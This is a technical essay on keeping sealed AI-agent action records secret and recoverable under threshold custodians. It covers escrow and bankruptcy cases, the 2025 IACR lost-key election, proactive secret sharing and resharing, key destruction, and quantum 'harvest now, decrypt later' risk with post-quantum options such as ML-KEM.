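Even a customer with a valid reason to end a contract with a bankrupt supplier may have to ask the court first. In a 1987 case that Raymond describes, the buyer Codex ended its contract with Computer Communications, a bankrupt computer supplier. Codex relied first on a bankruptcy clause and later on an ordinary right to terminate with notice. An appeals court held that Codex should have asked for permission either way, and Codex had to pay punitive damages.

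Bankruptcy can stop an arbitration just before it produces a result. Fox's *In re Quad Systems Corporation* describes a dispute over jointly developed machinery and software, though not over an escrow. After eleven days of hearings, which cost Quad more than $650,000, the arbitrator said on 13 December 2000 that Quad had improperly abandoned the project. Quad filed for bankruptcy five days later. The filing automatically stayed the arbitration, and Quad's opponent, Samsung, had to ask the bankruptcy court for permission to continue.

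A customer can also lose in court because of the wording of its contract. Bluberi, a Canadian maker of casino machines, had licensed software to a company called AGS and put the source code in escrow. After Bluberi became insolvent, AGS asked an American court in March 2016 to make Bluberi perform under section 365(n). The court refused about ten weeks later. Barnes (2016) explains in *In re Bluberi Gaming Technologies, Inc* that the section requires only the performance the contract provides for, and that AGS had not shown a contractual right to what it wanted.

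Morgan Lewis (2014) recommends that the contract say the supplier "hereby grants" a licence that the customer can use only after a release event, rather than that it "shall grant" one later. The customer then already has the right when the supplier files for bankruptcy.

Štorha concludes that escrow does not seem a viable way to protect customers when a supplier goes bankrupt. This seems too pessimistic for American law, because section 365(n) of the Bankruptcy Code covers escrow agreements. Westermeier and Warden (2010) write that collecting escrowed code "may be an exception" to the automatic stay. But a customer whose software has just failed may not have time to wait for a court to decide whether it is.

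The parts supplier in the order dispute would probably have even less protection if the buyer went bankrupt in the United States. Section 365(n) protects licensees of intellectual property, but the supplier is only a creditor with an unpaid invoice. The automatic stay could stop its arbitration against the buyer. Custodians who opened the buyer's records without the court's permission might also be accused of taking control of the buyer's property, although this is untested. The two firms could at least avoid making bankruptcy itself an opening condition, and could give the custodians authority when sealing each record instead of promising to give it later.

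The trustee may be more willing to open the record than the buyer's managers were. If the figure in the entry is 400, the trustee can reject a €72,000 claim and leave more money for the other creditors. A trustee also has no reason to protect a purchasing manager who took kickbacks.

### How far the comparison holds

Source code escrow and sealed records both rely on a neutral holder, a written condition and a deposit that may turn out to be useless. They differ most in what the holder can read. The Iron Mountain form requires a supplier that deposits encrypted files to include the decryption keys, so a single company can read everything. That company promises only reasonable care in protecting the deposit. If it receives a subpoena, it must tell both sides where the law allows, but may then comply. With a 3-of-5 threshold, a subpoena to one custodian is not enough to open a sealed record.

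However, an escrow agent can build and run deposited source code because it can read the code. Custodians cannot test a sealed record this way without opening it, so they depend on proofs about the ciphertext. Manual testing would also be impractical for 1,000 new entries a month, whereas a software supplier might release only a few versions a year.

The rule that silence means consent suits source code better than agent records. IGT owns its code, so it is reasonable to let IGT decide whether to object. The buyer's log also holds other people's secrets, and the buyer may not care enough to object on their behalf. The Iron Mountain form gives outsiders no rights. An arbitrator should therefore review a request to open a log even if the buyer does not reply.

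A mistaken release of an agent's record is also harder to contain than a mistaken release of source code. Source code that was a trade secret can't be made secret again after a leak, but copyright still limits what the customer can do with it, and a court can order the customer to stop using it. A competitor who has read the buyer's spending limit can use that number in the next negotiation without copying anything, and the buyer would struggle to prove it.

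If a source code deposit turns out to be useless, the customer can usually buy or write other software, at a cost, but if a sealed record is useless, nobody can recreate what the purchasing manager saw on her screen when she approved the order.

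## What happens when keys are lost or custodians leave?

In November 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR), a professional body for cryptographers, could not read the result of its election. The election was for seven posts and used Helios, a voting system that encrypts every ballot (IACR, 2025). Three trustees each held part of the key, and decrypting the result required all three parts. Voting ran from 17 October to 16 November, according to *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key* (Turner, 2025). Two trustees then supplied their decryption shares, but the third, Moti Yung, had lost his private key.

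*When your security is too secure* (Gutmann, 2025) reproduces the association's explanation. The association had required all three parts so that no two trustees could collude to fix the result or read individual votes. It called the loss "an honest but unfortunate human mistake" and said that nobody could obtain the result. heise online's *WTF* notes that the public election page showed whose key was missing, so members could check part of this account.

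The association reran the vote from 21 November to 20 December, with the same voters and candidates. It switched to a 2-of-3 rule and promised clearer written procedures for trustees. Yung resigned, and Michel Abdalla replaced him. In the comments on Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025), readers pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the old rule had prevented. One suggested a 3-of-5 rule instead.

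If an election's keys are lost, members can vote again, but the buyer's agent cannot show what it did last March by placing the same order again. Custodians of sealed records therefore have to replace lost key shares while enough others remain to do so.

### Renewing the shares without changing the key

A 3-of-5 rule also weakens over time. An attacker can break into one custodian this year, another in two years and a third in five, keeping a copy of each key share. If the attacker has a 5% chance each year of breaking into any given custodian, the chance that they hold at least three of the five shares after ten years is about 32%.

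Herzberg, Jarecki and colleagues (1995), in *Proactive Secret Sharing*, showed how to make stolen shares obsolete. At regular intervals, the custodians replace all their shares with new ones for the same private key:

1. Each custodian chooses a random polynomial whose value at zero is zero.
2. It privately sends each other custodian the value of this polynomial at that custodian's point.
3. Each custodian adds all the values, including its own, to its old share.
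4. It erases the old share and the values it used.

In the toy example, suppose the five polynomials add up to 2x + 5x² (mod 11).

| Custodian | Old share | Value added | New share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 9 |
| 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Custodian 4's share stays the same by chance, which happens one time in 11 here and practically never with a real key. The new shares of custodians 1, 2 and 3 still give the private key:

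3·10 − 3·7 + 1·9 = 18 = 7 (mod 11).

An attacker who stole custodian 1's old share, 3, and later steals the new shares 7 and 9 gets the wrong key:

3·3 − 3·7 + 1·9 = −3 = 8 (mod 11).

The private key is still 7, so the public key is still 13 and every record sealed before the renewal opens as before. For the ciphertext (8, 16), custodians 1, 2 and 3 now compute the decryption shares 3, 12 and 9, which combine into the same mask, 12.

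The attacker now has to break into three custodians between two renewals. In an example from Herzberg and colleagues, a secret lasts five years, and weekly renewal cuts the attacker's time from five years to one week. At the 5% rate, renewing once a year and removing any intruder each time cuts the ten-year risk from 32% to about 1.2%.

A dishonest custodian could destroy the key by choosing a polynomial that isn't zero at zero. If its value there were 1, the new shares would combine to give 8, and no existing record would open. The custodians prevent this with the public checks they used during key generation. If a custodian receives a value that fails the check, it accuses the sender, who must reveal the value and prove that it matches the encrypted message. The others then exclude whichever of the two cheated.

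The custodians also have to replace the keys that protect their messages to each other. Otherwise, an attacker who has custodian 1's old share and can decrypt its messages can add up the values and compute the new share, 10.

### Rebuilding a lost share

The same paper explains how custodians can restore a colleague's lost share without learning it. Suppose custodian 3 loses its new share, 9. If custodians 1, 2 and 4 sent it their own shares, it would learn the private key, so they first disguise the shares by adding random polynomials that are zero at custodian 3's point instead of at x = 0. If these polynomials add up to x² − 2x − 3, which is 7, 8 and 5 at the other three custodians' points, their shares of 10, 7 and 5 become 6, 4 and 10.

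Custodian 3 computes the value at its own point, with the Lagrange coefficients for x = 3:

−4·6 + 1·4 + 4·10 = 20 = 9 (mod 11).

This is the lost share. If custodian 3 tries to compute the private key from the same three numbers, it gets 4 instead of 7, because the disguise disappears only at custodian 3's own point.

Yung is one of this method's four authors. The method could not have saved the 2025 election, because rebuilding a share takes as many surviving shares as opening a record does. Under a 3-of-3 rule, custodians who lose one share can neither rebuild it nor open the record. Under a 3-of-5 rule, this happens at the third loss, unless they have rebuilt the shares lost earlier. Custodians should therefore rebuild a share as soon as they discover it is missing.

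### Old shares that nobody erased

Renewal protects the records only if custodians erase their old shares. If custodians 1, 2 and 3 keep their old shares of 3, 5 and 2, those shares still give the private key, 7, after any number of renewals. At least three of the five custodians must erase their old shares at each renewal, so that at most two survive.

This matters most when custodians leave. Three former custodians who kept their shares can open every record from their time. Because the public key has not changed, they can also open records that the firms sealed after they left. Raising the threshold to 4-of-7 for the new custodians does not help, because the former ones still need only three old shares.

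The firms can protect future records by having each new group of custodians generate a fresh key. The group also takes over the old key so that the old records can still be opened, but a fresh key can't protect those records in the same way. Somebody could decrypt their data keys and re-encrypt them under the new public key, but a former custodian may already have copied the original ciphertexts.

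Former custodians may also be cheaper to bribe, because they have no more fees to lose and may have their deposits back. The contract could keep the penalties in force after a custodian leaves and hold back part of its deposit for several years, although penalties are hard to collect from an organisation that has closed.

### Handing the key to new custodians

A departing custodian should not give its share to a successor, because it could keep a copy. Instead, the old group can create a new set of shares for the new group, a method called resharing. Each old custodian splits its share among the new custodians, who combine the pieces with the usual coefficients. *DMM* (2024) describes the basic method and applies it to machine learning, but it works the same way for custodians.

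Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the shares 10, 7 and 9 and hand over to three new custodians, A, B and C, any two of whom should be able to open a record. Because the threshold is two, each old custodian chooses a random line whose value at zero is its own share, then gives A, B and C the line's values at 1, 2 and 3.

| | Line (mod 11) | A receives | B receives | C receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
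| Custodian 1 | 10 + 3x | 2 | 5 | 8 |
| Custodian 2 | 7 + x | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Custodian 3 | 9 + 4x | 2 | 6 | 10 |
| Combined with 3, −3 and 1 | 7 + 10x | 6 | 5 | 4 |

The new shares are 6, 5 and 4. A and B can recover the key as 2·6 − 5 = 7, although nobody computed it during the handover. The new custodians can check each line against the old custodian's verification key. They must also agree on whose pieces to use, because shares built from different sets of old custodians' pieces may not recover the key when combined.

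*Pivot* (2026), which reshares the key of a different threshold protocol, notes that a handover takes more work than a single use of the key but far less than replacing the key and re-encrypting all the data. Avoiding re-encryption also helps keep sealed records secret, because re-encrypting them normally exposes the data keys to someone.

*CHURP* (Maram, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) addresses attackers who are active during the handover. Suppose an attacker controls two old custodians and two new ones. If both groups briefly hold points on the same parabola, the attacker has four points and needs only three. CHURP therefore hides the key in a polynomial with two variables, of degree two in one and degree four in the other. Normally the custodians use the first variable, and any three can open a record. During the handover they switch to the second, so that five shares are needed to recover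 the key. They randomise the polynomial and then switch back.

To raise the threshold, the new group adds a random polynomial of higher degree. To lower it, the old group creates imaginary custodians whose shares are public, so fewer secret shares are needed.

A CHURP handover needs more of the old custodians than an opening does. If two of them may send false values, five must be present to guarantee three correct ones. The order case has only five custodians, so each should stay until the handover is complete. A group that expects one member to disappear without notice would need at least six.

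A handover among about 100 custodians took 2.92 seconds when all the servers were in one region and 4.54 seconds when they were on several continents. The custodians exchanged 2.3 MB, compared with 5.3 GB for an earlier scheme. By Maram and colleagues' formula, five custodians would exchange about 7 KB. These figures are for handovers in which nobody cheats. If somebody does, the custodians switch to a slower version that sends everything through the blockchain. The tests also kept the same members throughout and used a trusted server in place of the blockchain.

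CHURP assumes that messages arrive within a known time. Later schemes drop this assumption, so a slow network cannot make an honest custodian look dishonest. *Long Live The Honey Badger* (Yurek, Xiang and colleagues) presents the scheme that papers on the newest ones use for comparison. *Optimistic Asynchronous Dynamic-committee Proactive Secret Sharing* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) estimates that its scheme needs 19 to 100 times less communication when all goes well, and 8 to 14 times less in the worst case. The new scheme took 1.9 to 8 seconds for groups of 4 to 64.

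Other recent schemes move many secrets at once. *GoSSamer* (Xing, Liu and colleagues, 2025) moved 30,000 secrets between groups of 31 in 71.8 seconds, compared with 1,417.9 seconds for the scheme by Yurek and colleagues. *Computationally and Communication Efficient Batched Asynchronous DPSS from Lightweight Cryptography* (Bandarupalli, Ji and colleagues, 2025) moved 100,000 secrets between groups of 112 in under a minute. Both schemes rely on hashes and symmetric encryption, which should resist quantum computers. However, this protects only the handover, and a quantum computer could still break the records' ElGamal encryption.

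Such speeds matter for a service that holds separate keys for thousands of clients, or for an operator that splits every data key directly among the custodians. Five custodians who share one key per month would gain almost nothing from the extra speed. They may even be worse off, because schemes without time limits tolerate only fewer than a third of the custodians being dishonest. Withstanding two dishonest custodians would therefore require seven custodians instead of five.

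Practice lags behind the research here too. The *CHURP* code repository describes the software as an academic prototype not meant for deployment. A design document from Oasis, a blockchain network that runs programs in enclaves, proposes using CHURP for the network's key managers. The document acknowledges that with the existing method, breaking into one key manager's enclave would reveal past secrets.

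### Backups and drills

Backups protect against lost keys, but every copy of a key share can also be stolen. If three custodians back up their servers with the same cloud company, that company holds three shares and can read every record by itself, even though the contract describes a 3-of-5 rule. Even with separate backups, the chance of a secret reading rises from 0.116% to 0.80% if each backup has its own 5% risk of theft.

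A custodian can split the backup of its share between two employees. If the share is 10, one could keep 4 and the other 6. But the custodian loses the backup if either employee loses their part.

Backups also interfere with renewal. After custodian 1's share changes from 3 to 10, a backup of the 3 is useless for repairs, because decryption shares computed from it fail the check against the new verification key. But an attacker collecting old shares can still use it. Custodians must therefore replace their backups at every renewal, which is difficult with automatic systems that keep a year of daily copies.

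A custodian may not need a backup for isolated losses, since the other custodians can rebuild a lost share. Rebuilding fails if a faulty software update wipes three shares in one night, so a group whose custodians run the same software should keep at least some backups offline.

Herzberg and colleagues recommend regular tests to find lost or altered shares. In their test, each custodian publishes its copy of everyone's verification keys, and the majority's version shows whose share needs repair. But a custodian that has lost its share could still copy its verification key from a public list, so this test could miss the loss. A better test is to have all five custodians decrypt a dummy record and attach the usual proofs, which none of them can do without its share.

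A drill should test how custodians respond as well as the arithmetic. The firms can send a test request without warning and measure how long someone at each custodian takes to read it, find the hardware, remember the password and answer. They should mark the request as a test in the public log. They should rehearse renewals and handovers on a test key, since a bug like the one that stopped drand's first expansion could destroy the real key. During a real renewal, custodians should erase their old shares only after the new ones have opened a test record.

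### When a custodian closes or refuses

Herzberg and colleagues treat a disconnected server like a corrupt one. This is enough for the mathematics, but a contract has to distinguish between a custodian that has lost its share, one that is closing and one that refuses to help.

An organisation that plans to close can give six months' notice and take part in a handover, but one that goes bankrupt may be gone within days, and its liquidator may sell the server with the share still on it. The remaining custodians should then immediately renew their shares, which makes the share on the server obsolete, and create a new share for a successor. They should do the same after a merger, because if one of the two audit firms in the order case buys the other, it holds two of the five shares.

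The firms should name possible successors in advance and sign their approval of each handover, so that honest custodians know which requests to ignore. Three custodians could still hand the key to whomever they like, but those three could already read everything.

The operator may also close. If a buyer that pays custodians yearly goes bankrupt, the custodians have little reason to keep its key shares, and the supplier may lose its evidence just when it needs it. The buyer can avoid this by paying for the whole retention period in advance, preferably into an account that releases the money year by year so that custodians cannot take it all and leave.

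Three custodians who refuse a justified opening can block their own replacement, because resharing also takes three shares. The firms therefore have to replace unreliable custodians early, ideally after the first failed drill.

However, a power to replace custodians can be misused. A custodian may refuse to release its share because it has noticed that the arbitrator's order is forged, and the forger may then try to have that custodian replaced with a less careful one. The contract could forbid changes while a request is pending, except to replace a lost share or a custodian that has closed. It could also require custodians to give written reasons for any refusal, so that the arbitrator can tell a justified objection from obstruction.

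### Destroying the key when retention ends

The firms may eventually want the records to become unreadable. Finding every copy of 1,000 ciphertexts is practically impossible, especially if the storage was public. Instead, the custodians can destroy their key shares. Once three of the five have done so, every copy becomes unreadable.

Destroying a private key destroys every record sealed under the matching public key. If the firms used one key for ten years, they would have to keep the oldest entries as long as the newest. With a new key each month, they can destroy March's key when March's retention period ends and keep April's.

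If a dispute over three entries in March's log is still open when the key is due to be destroyed, the custodians can postpone the destruction, but this also preserves the unrelated entries. Or the arbitrator can open the three entries and seal them again under a later key, but must then read them before knowing whether the case requires it. The public log should list each planned destruction several weeks ahead, so that a firm or a regulator can ask for a delay.

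Nobody can prove that every copy of a share has been deleted. A share is a number, and copying it leaves no mark on the original or the copy. A custodian can sign a statement that it has deleted everything, but it may be lying or may have forgotten a backup. An enclave can attest that its program deletes the share, but its host may have kept an older encrypted copy that the enclave can still read.

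Witnesses can watch a custodian shred the hardware device that holds its share. This is good evidence that the share no longer exists if the device generated the share itself and never allowed anyone to export it. But the custodian cannot back up such a share, and loses it if the device fails early. The firms therefore have to choose between easier recovery during the retention period and more convincing destruction after it.

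Regular renewal also makes a key easier to destroy, because stray copies of its shares are useful only in sets of three from the same period. If the custodians renewed their shares every year, nobody could rebuild the key from a backup tape from 2027, a stolen laptop from 2029 and a former employee's copy from 2031.

Destroying the shares also doesn't delete readable copies. The buyer may still have its own log, and an arbitrator may have kept the entries from an earlier case. The contract should give these copies the same expiry date as the key, although the firms will again have to take each holder's word that it has deleted them.

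## Will records sealed today stay sealed for as long as they must?

Destroying the key shares makes a record unreadable only if nobody can compute the private key from the public one. A large enough quantum computer could do that. None exists yet, but an attacker can copy ciphertexts now and keep them until one does, a strategy known as "harvest now, decrypt later".

Mascelli and Rodden (2025) examine this risk for distributed ledgers in *Harvest Now Decrypt Later*, a Federal Reserve staff paper that uses Bitcoin as its example. Anyone can join Bitcoin's network and keep a copy of the whole ledger. Mascelli and Rodden argue that the network could adopt new cryptography in time to protect its funds and the integrity of its ledger, but they find no adequate remedy for the privacy of transactions already recorded. Decryption would reveal more from a public log of encrypted agent records than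 from Bitcoin, where most transaction data is already public.

If the buyer re-encrypts its March order in 2030 and deletes the original, anyone who copied the old ciphertext in 2026 still has it. Deletion only stops people who have not copied it yet, and data on a blockchain can't be deleted. Resharing the key doesn't protect the copies either, because the public key stays the same.

### What a quantum computer would break

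In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm that computes private keys from public ones. The toy public key is 13, which is 2^7 modulo 23. Consider the function

F(a, b) = 2^a · 13^b (mod 23).

Adding 7 to a and subtracting 1 from b leaves the result unchanged, so F(0, 1) and F(7, 0) are both 13. A quantum computer can find such a repeating pattern efficiently even when the numbers are enormous, and the pattern contains the private key, which is 7 in this example.

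The attacker doesn't need any custodians, so a higher threshold makes no difference. A single computation opens every record that any client has sealed under that public key.

No computer can break Shamir's method itself, because two shares contain no information about the key. But threshold ElGamal also publishes 13, which is enough to determine 7. So Shamir's guarantee holds only if nobody publishes anything else from which the secret can be computed.

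Symmetric encryption and hashes resist quantum attacks much better than public-key cryptography does. Grover's algorithm, the best general quantum search, needs about the square root of the usual number of attempts, which is still 2^128 for a 256-bit key or salt. PQShield's *NIST recommends timelines for transitioning cryptographic algorithms* notes that the planned transition excludes symmetric standards, except those at the weaker 112-bit level.

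| Part of the sealed record | Against a large quantum computer |
|---|---|
| Data key under threshold ElGamal | Readable |
| Keyword tags based on pairings | Readable |
| The value y = g^x, published for a proof | Reveals x, and with it the data key |
| Record encrypted with a 256-bit symmetric key | Holds |
| Commitment H(record, salt) | Stays hiding and binding |
| Shamir shares that custodians keep privately | Fewer than three reveal nothing |
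| Shamir shares posted in encrypted form | Only as safe as that encryption |

A record could therefore lose its secrecy and still be good evidence, because the buyer could not replace the committed 4,000 with 400.

### Mosca's inequality

Michele Mosca, a quantum computing researcher, proposed a simple test. Let X be the number of years the data must stay secret, Y the years until the operator has changed its encryption, and Z the years until an attack works. If

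X + Y > Z,

somebody can read the last records sealed under the old encryption too early. In Mascelli and Rodden's example, data must stay secret for ten years, migration takes two and the attack comes after five. Since 12 is more than 5, the data is exposed even though the migration finished three years before the attack.

Suppose the two firms start sealing records with threshold ElGamal in October 2026, need two years to migrate and want ten years of secrecy. Their last ElGamal record, from October 2028, must stay secret until October 2038. If an attack works in October 2035, Z is nine years and that record can be opened three years early. The first record, from October 2026, can be opened one year early. A faster migration would protect later records but not the first, because the ten years of secrecy it needs (X) already exceed Z.

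The answer depends heavily on what the record contains. The secrecy periods below are only assumptions, with the same two-year migration.

| Content | Secrecy needed | Safe if no attack works before |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer's spending limit | 1 year | October 2029 |
| Rival suppliers' prices | 3 years | October 2031 |
| A log under a ten-year confidentiality clause | 10 years | October 2038 |
| A job applicant's medical details | 50 years | October 2078 |

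X should be how long a record's contents stay sensitive, not how long the record must be kept. The EU AI Act requires a recruiting agent's log to be kept for at least six months, but an applicant's medical details remain sensitive long after that.

Nobody knows Z. Mascelli and Rodden cite a 2024 survey for the Global Risk Institute in which one in three experts expected a successful attack before 2032. Exame's *Maior crise de cibersegurança da história está próxima* (2026) reports that until 2024 the same institute put the chance of an attack within ten years below 20%, and that it now considers one "quite possible" in that time. The two accounts of the earlier estimate are hard to reconcile, and both rest on expert opinion. Even so, an attack before 2032 would expose the records in the last two rows of the table.

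### How large a machine it would take

Qubits, the basic units of a quantum computer, make frequent errors, so designers combine many physical qubits into one reliable logical qubit. *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers with less than a million noisy qubits* (Gidney, 2025) estimates that a machine with under a million physical qubits could break RSA-2048, a widely used form of public-key encryption, in less than a week. In 2019, Gidney and Martin Ekerå had estimated that this would take 20 million qubits and eight hours.

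Much of the saving comes from storing idle qubits more densely. Gidney's design has 1,280 idle logical qubits, each made of 430 physical qubits, and 131 active ones, each made of 1,352. With another 170,352 physical qubits for processing, the total is 897,864. He assumes one error per 1,000 operations and a round of error correction every microsecond. Under those assumptions, he sees no way to cut the total by another factor of ten.

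Later estimates assume different error-correcting codes or types of qubit. *A Scenario-Based Evaluation of CRQC+AI Vulnerability Spectrum for TLS 1.3 Cryptographic Dependencies* (2026) describes Pinnacle, a design by the company Iceberg Quantum that uses newer error-correcting codes. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) bases its estimate on qubits designed to resist one type of error, and cites another estimate for trapped ions. Live Science's *Quantum computers need just 10,000 qubits* reports on a design that uses single atoms held by lasers.

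Sealed records use elliptic curves, whose keys are much shorter than RSA keys and take a smaller quantum computer to break. Babbush, Zalcman and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that 1,200 logical qubits are enough to break Bitcoin's 256-bit curve.

| Estimate | Target | Physical qubits | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney | RSA-2048 | Under 1 million | Under a week |
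| Babbush and colleagues | 256-bit curve | Under 500,000 | Minutes |
| Pinnacle | RSA-2048 | Under 100,000 | Not given |
| Single atoms | RSA-2048 | 26,000 | About seven months |
| Cat qubits | RSA-2048 | 22,593 | 3.14 days |
| Trapped ions | 256-bit curve | 20,000 | 26 days |

Babbush and colleagues withheld their quantum circuits to avoid helping attackers, and published a zero-knowledge proof that the circuits exist. The method did not stay secret for long. By June, *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026) had described circuits for the main step that need 1,192 logical qubits, compared with 1,175 for the withheld version.

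A thief who wants to intercept a Bitcoin payment has only minutes, but someone with a harvested log can wait and use a slow machine. Using a new key each month gives some protection against such a machine. Breaking ten years of monthly keys would take about eight and a half years at 26 days per key, but only 20 hours at ten minutes per key. An attacker who wants only last March's order needs to break just one key at either speed.

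According to *Quantum Horizon* (2026), today's largest machines have about 1,000 to 1,200 physical qubits, roughly 400 times fewer than Babbush and colleagues' estimate, and experiments have reached at most 96 logical qubits. The designs that need the fewest qubits also depend on techniques that nobody has tested at scale. *Brief introduction to post-quantum cryptography in industrial applications* (2026) notes that extending the newer error-correcting codes to large processors remains difficult. However, better algorithms have already cut the estimates twentyfold without hardware changes, so the present gap is a poor guide to Z.

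### Standards and deadlines

The US standards agency NIST finalised its first three post-quantum standards in August 2024 (Entrust, *How to Migrate Your Platform for Post-Quantum Cryptography*, 2026). One of them, ML-KEM, is based on Kyber and is used to establish encryption keys. The other two are for signatures.

*Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, a NIST draft (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024), proposes dates for retiring the old methods. According to Encryption Consulting, public-key methods with 112-bit security would be discouraged after 2030 and no longer approved after 2035. Encryption Consulting includes a 256-bit elliptic curve among them, but the best attack on such a curve without a quantum computer takes about 2^128 steps, so only the 2035 date should apply to it. Encryption Consulting also reports that the draft was still not final in mid-2026. Gidney supports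 both dates because he doesn't want security to depend on progress being slow, not because he expects a large enough quantum computer by 2030.

The US government has since set a faster schedule for its most important systems. Executive Order 14412 of June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), which cites harvesting as one of its reasons, requires these systems to use post-quantum key establishment by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures a year later. Putting key establishment first makes sense because an attacker can harvest encrypted data now but cannot forge signatures until a capable quantum computer exists. The order also calls for a rule that would hold covered federal contractors to the 2030 date.

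OMB's *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (2026) implements the order, and HSToday's *OMB Issues Federal Roadmap for Post-Quantum Cryptography Migration* reports that its five phases run until 2035. If the two firms took until then to migrate, Y would be nine years instead of two. Even if they met the 2030 deadline, four years of ElGamal ciphertexts would be public by then.

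### Encrypting a share to each custodian

The two firms could use ML-KEM now without waiting for a new threshold scheme. With ML-KEM, a sender uses the recipient's public key to produce a ciphertext and a fresh secret, and the recipient recovers the same secret with the private key. To seal an entry:

1. The operator encrypts the record with a 256-bit data key and splits that key into five Shamir shares.
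2. It uses ML-KEM to establish a separate secret with each custodian.
3. It encrypts each custodian's share, together with a hash of the label, under that custodian's secret.
4. In a dispute, three custodians decrypt their shares, check the label and send the shares to the adjudicator.

Each custodian can check the label alone before releasing anything, without the extra proof that threshold ElGamal needs. The operator could still send inconsistent shares, so it would need a post-quantum version of publicly verifiable secret sharing to prove that the shares are consistent.

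The added size is a modest drawback. An ML-KEM ciphertext takes 1,088 bytes at the middle security level, so five custodians need about 5.7 KB per entry, or 5.7 MB for the month's 1,000 entries. Key theft is a bigger problem, because if the encrypted shares are public, anyone who steals a custodian's ML-KEM key can decrypt that custodian's share of every record, including old ones. Renewing the shares doesn't help, because the thief can still decrypt the ones already published.

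ML-KEM is also much younger than elliptic-curve encryption, and someone may yet break it, perhaps with an ordinary computer. Hybrid encryption guards against this by using both. The operator splits the data key into two random parts that add up to it, then protects one with threshold ElGamal and the other with ML-KEM. An attacker must break both schemes to read the record. The custodians also need both parts to open it, so losing either decryption key makes the record unreadable.

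### Why lattice-based threshold decryption is harder

ML-KEM is a type of lattice-based encryption, which uses small random errors, or noise, to hide messages. A threshold version would let each custodian keep one key share for all records, as with ElGamal.

In a toy version modulo 97, the private key is s = 3, and an encrypted bit consists of two numbers, u = 41 and v = 75. The key holder computes

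v − u·s = 75 − 123 = −48 = 49 (mod 97).

A result near 0 means the bit is 0, and a result near 48, half the modulus, means the bit is 1. Here the result is 49, so the bit is 1. The difference between 49 and 48 is noise, which the key holder rounds away.

Suppose custodians 1, 2 and 3 hold the key shares 33, 6 and 19. They multiply these by u and get 92, 52 and 3, which combine with the usual coefficients:

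3·92 − 3·52 + 1·3 = 123 = 26 (mod 97).

Subtracting 26 from 75 gives 49 again. But anyone who sees custodian 3's decryption share, 3, can divide it by 41 modulo 97 to get the key share, 19. ElGamal avoids this by putting the key share in an exponent.

The custodians therefore add noise of their own. If they add 2, −1 and 3, their decryption shares become 94, 51 and 6, and the final result is 37. The bit is still correct because 37 is closer to 48 than to 0, but the coefficients have turned the errors into a total of 12. Custodians 3, 4 and 5 use the coefficients 10, −15 and 6, which would turn the same errors into 53. The result would be −4, and the adjudicator would read 0 instead of 1.

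Custodians also have to hide the noise that was there before they added any. *KyFrog* (2025), which describes a related encryption scheme, writes this noise as

E = e₂ + ⟨e₁, s⟩,

where the sender chooses the errors e₁ and e₂, and the brackets mean multiplying the entries of e₁ and s in pairs and adding the results. *Carry Your Fault* (2024) makes the same point, that the noise depends linearly on the private key. A dishonest operator who knows e₁ and e₂ and sees E exactly gets one equation about s, and enough such equations reveal the whole key. A single key holder publishes only the rounded message, but whoever combines decryption shares sees the number before rounding. The custodians' noise must therefore be much larger than E, which usually requires a larger modulus and longer ciphertexts. ML-KEM's modulus is only 3,329, which leaves little room.

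ML-KEM's check for altered ciphertexts is also awkward to split among custodians. *Exploring Side-Channel Protections in Hardware Implementations of PQC ML-KEM Verification* (2026) explains that the recipient decrypts the message, encrypts it again and compares the result with the original ciphertext. Custodians using TDH2 can check a ciphertext before decrypting anything, but with ML-KEM they would have to run the whole check jointly, including its hash functions, on a message that none of them may see. *Ciphertext Malleability in Lattice-Based KEMs as a Countermeasure to Side Channel Analysis* (2024) says that hashing a disguised message adds a lot of overhead even within one device, and five custodians would have to do it over a network.

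Researchers have designed lattice-based threshold schemes, including some that can trace colluders, but none of NIST's three 2024 standards covers splitting a decryption key among custodians. For a group of five, encrypting to each custodian separately with ML-KEM is simpler and uses a finished standard. A threshold scheme would save more space in groups of hundreds.

### Public or restricted storage

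Another way to prevent harvesting is to keep ciphertexts out of public view. EigenAI and *Notarized Agents* publish their ciphertexts. The Flight Recorder puts only the root of its Merkle tree on the blockchain, so anyone who harvests it gets a hash and no encrypted record to attack.

Public copies are hard to lose, but protecting them later is also difficult. PYMNTS's *Treasury Unveils Post-Quantum Readiness Task Force* points out that a decentralised network, unlike a bank's database, has no single administrator who can upgrade it. With restricted storage, the evidence depends on whoever runs the store, and a buyer who runs it can block an opening by deleting the ciphertext.

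Because the record's own symmetric encryption should hold, the firms could publish that ciphertext and restrict only the encrypted data key.

| | Both ciphertexts public | Only the commitment public | Only the encrypted data key restricted |
|---|---|---|---|
| A harvester with a quantum computer gets | The record, if the data key is under ElGamal | Nothing | Nothing |
| If the restricted store fails | There is none | The record is lost | The record is lost |
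| Data in the restricted store | None | All encrypted records and data keys | About 80 KB for 1,000 ElGamal-encrypted data keys |

A store that small is cheap to copy, but as with replicated enclaves, each copy is another target.

For secrets that must last for decades, the operator could avoid long-term public-key encryption by splitting each data key with Shamir's method and giving the shares directly to the custodians, who would keep them offline. At 32 bytes per share, each custodian would store only 32 KB a month, or under 4 MB over ten years, so direct sharing would be less cumbersome than it seemed when compared with TDH2.

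The shares also need protection during delivery, since an attacker can record internet traffic and decrypt it later. The operator can send them over a hybrid connection or hand them over on a drive. When a custodian leaves, the group must reshare every data key instead of one private key.
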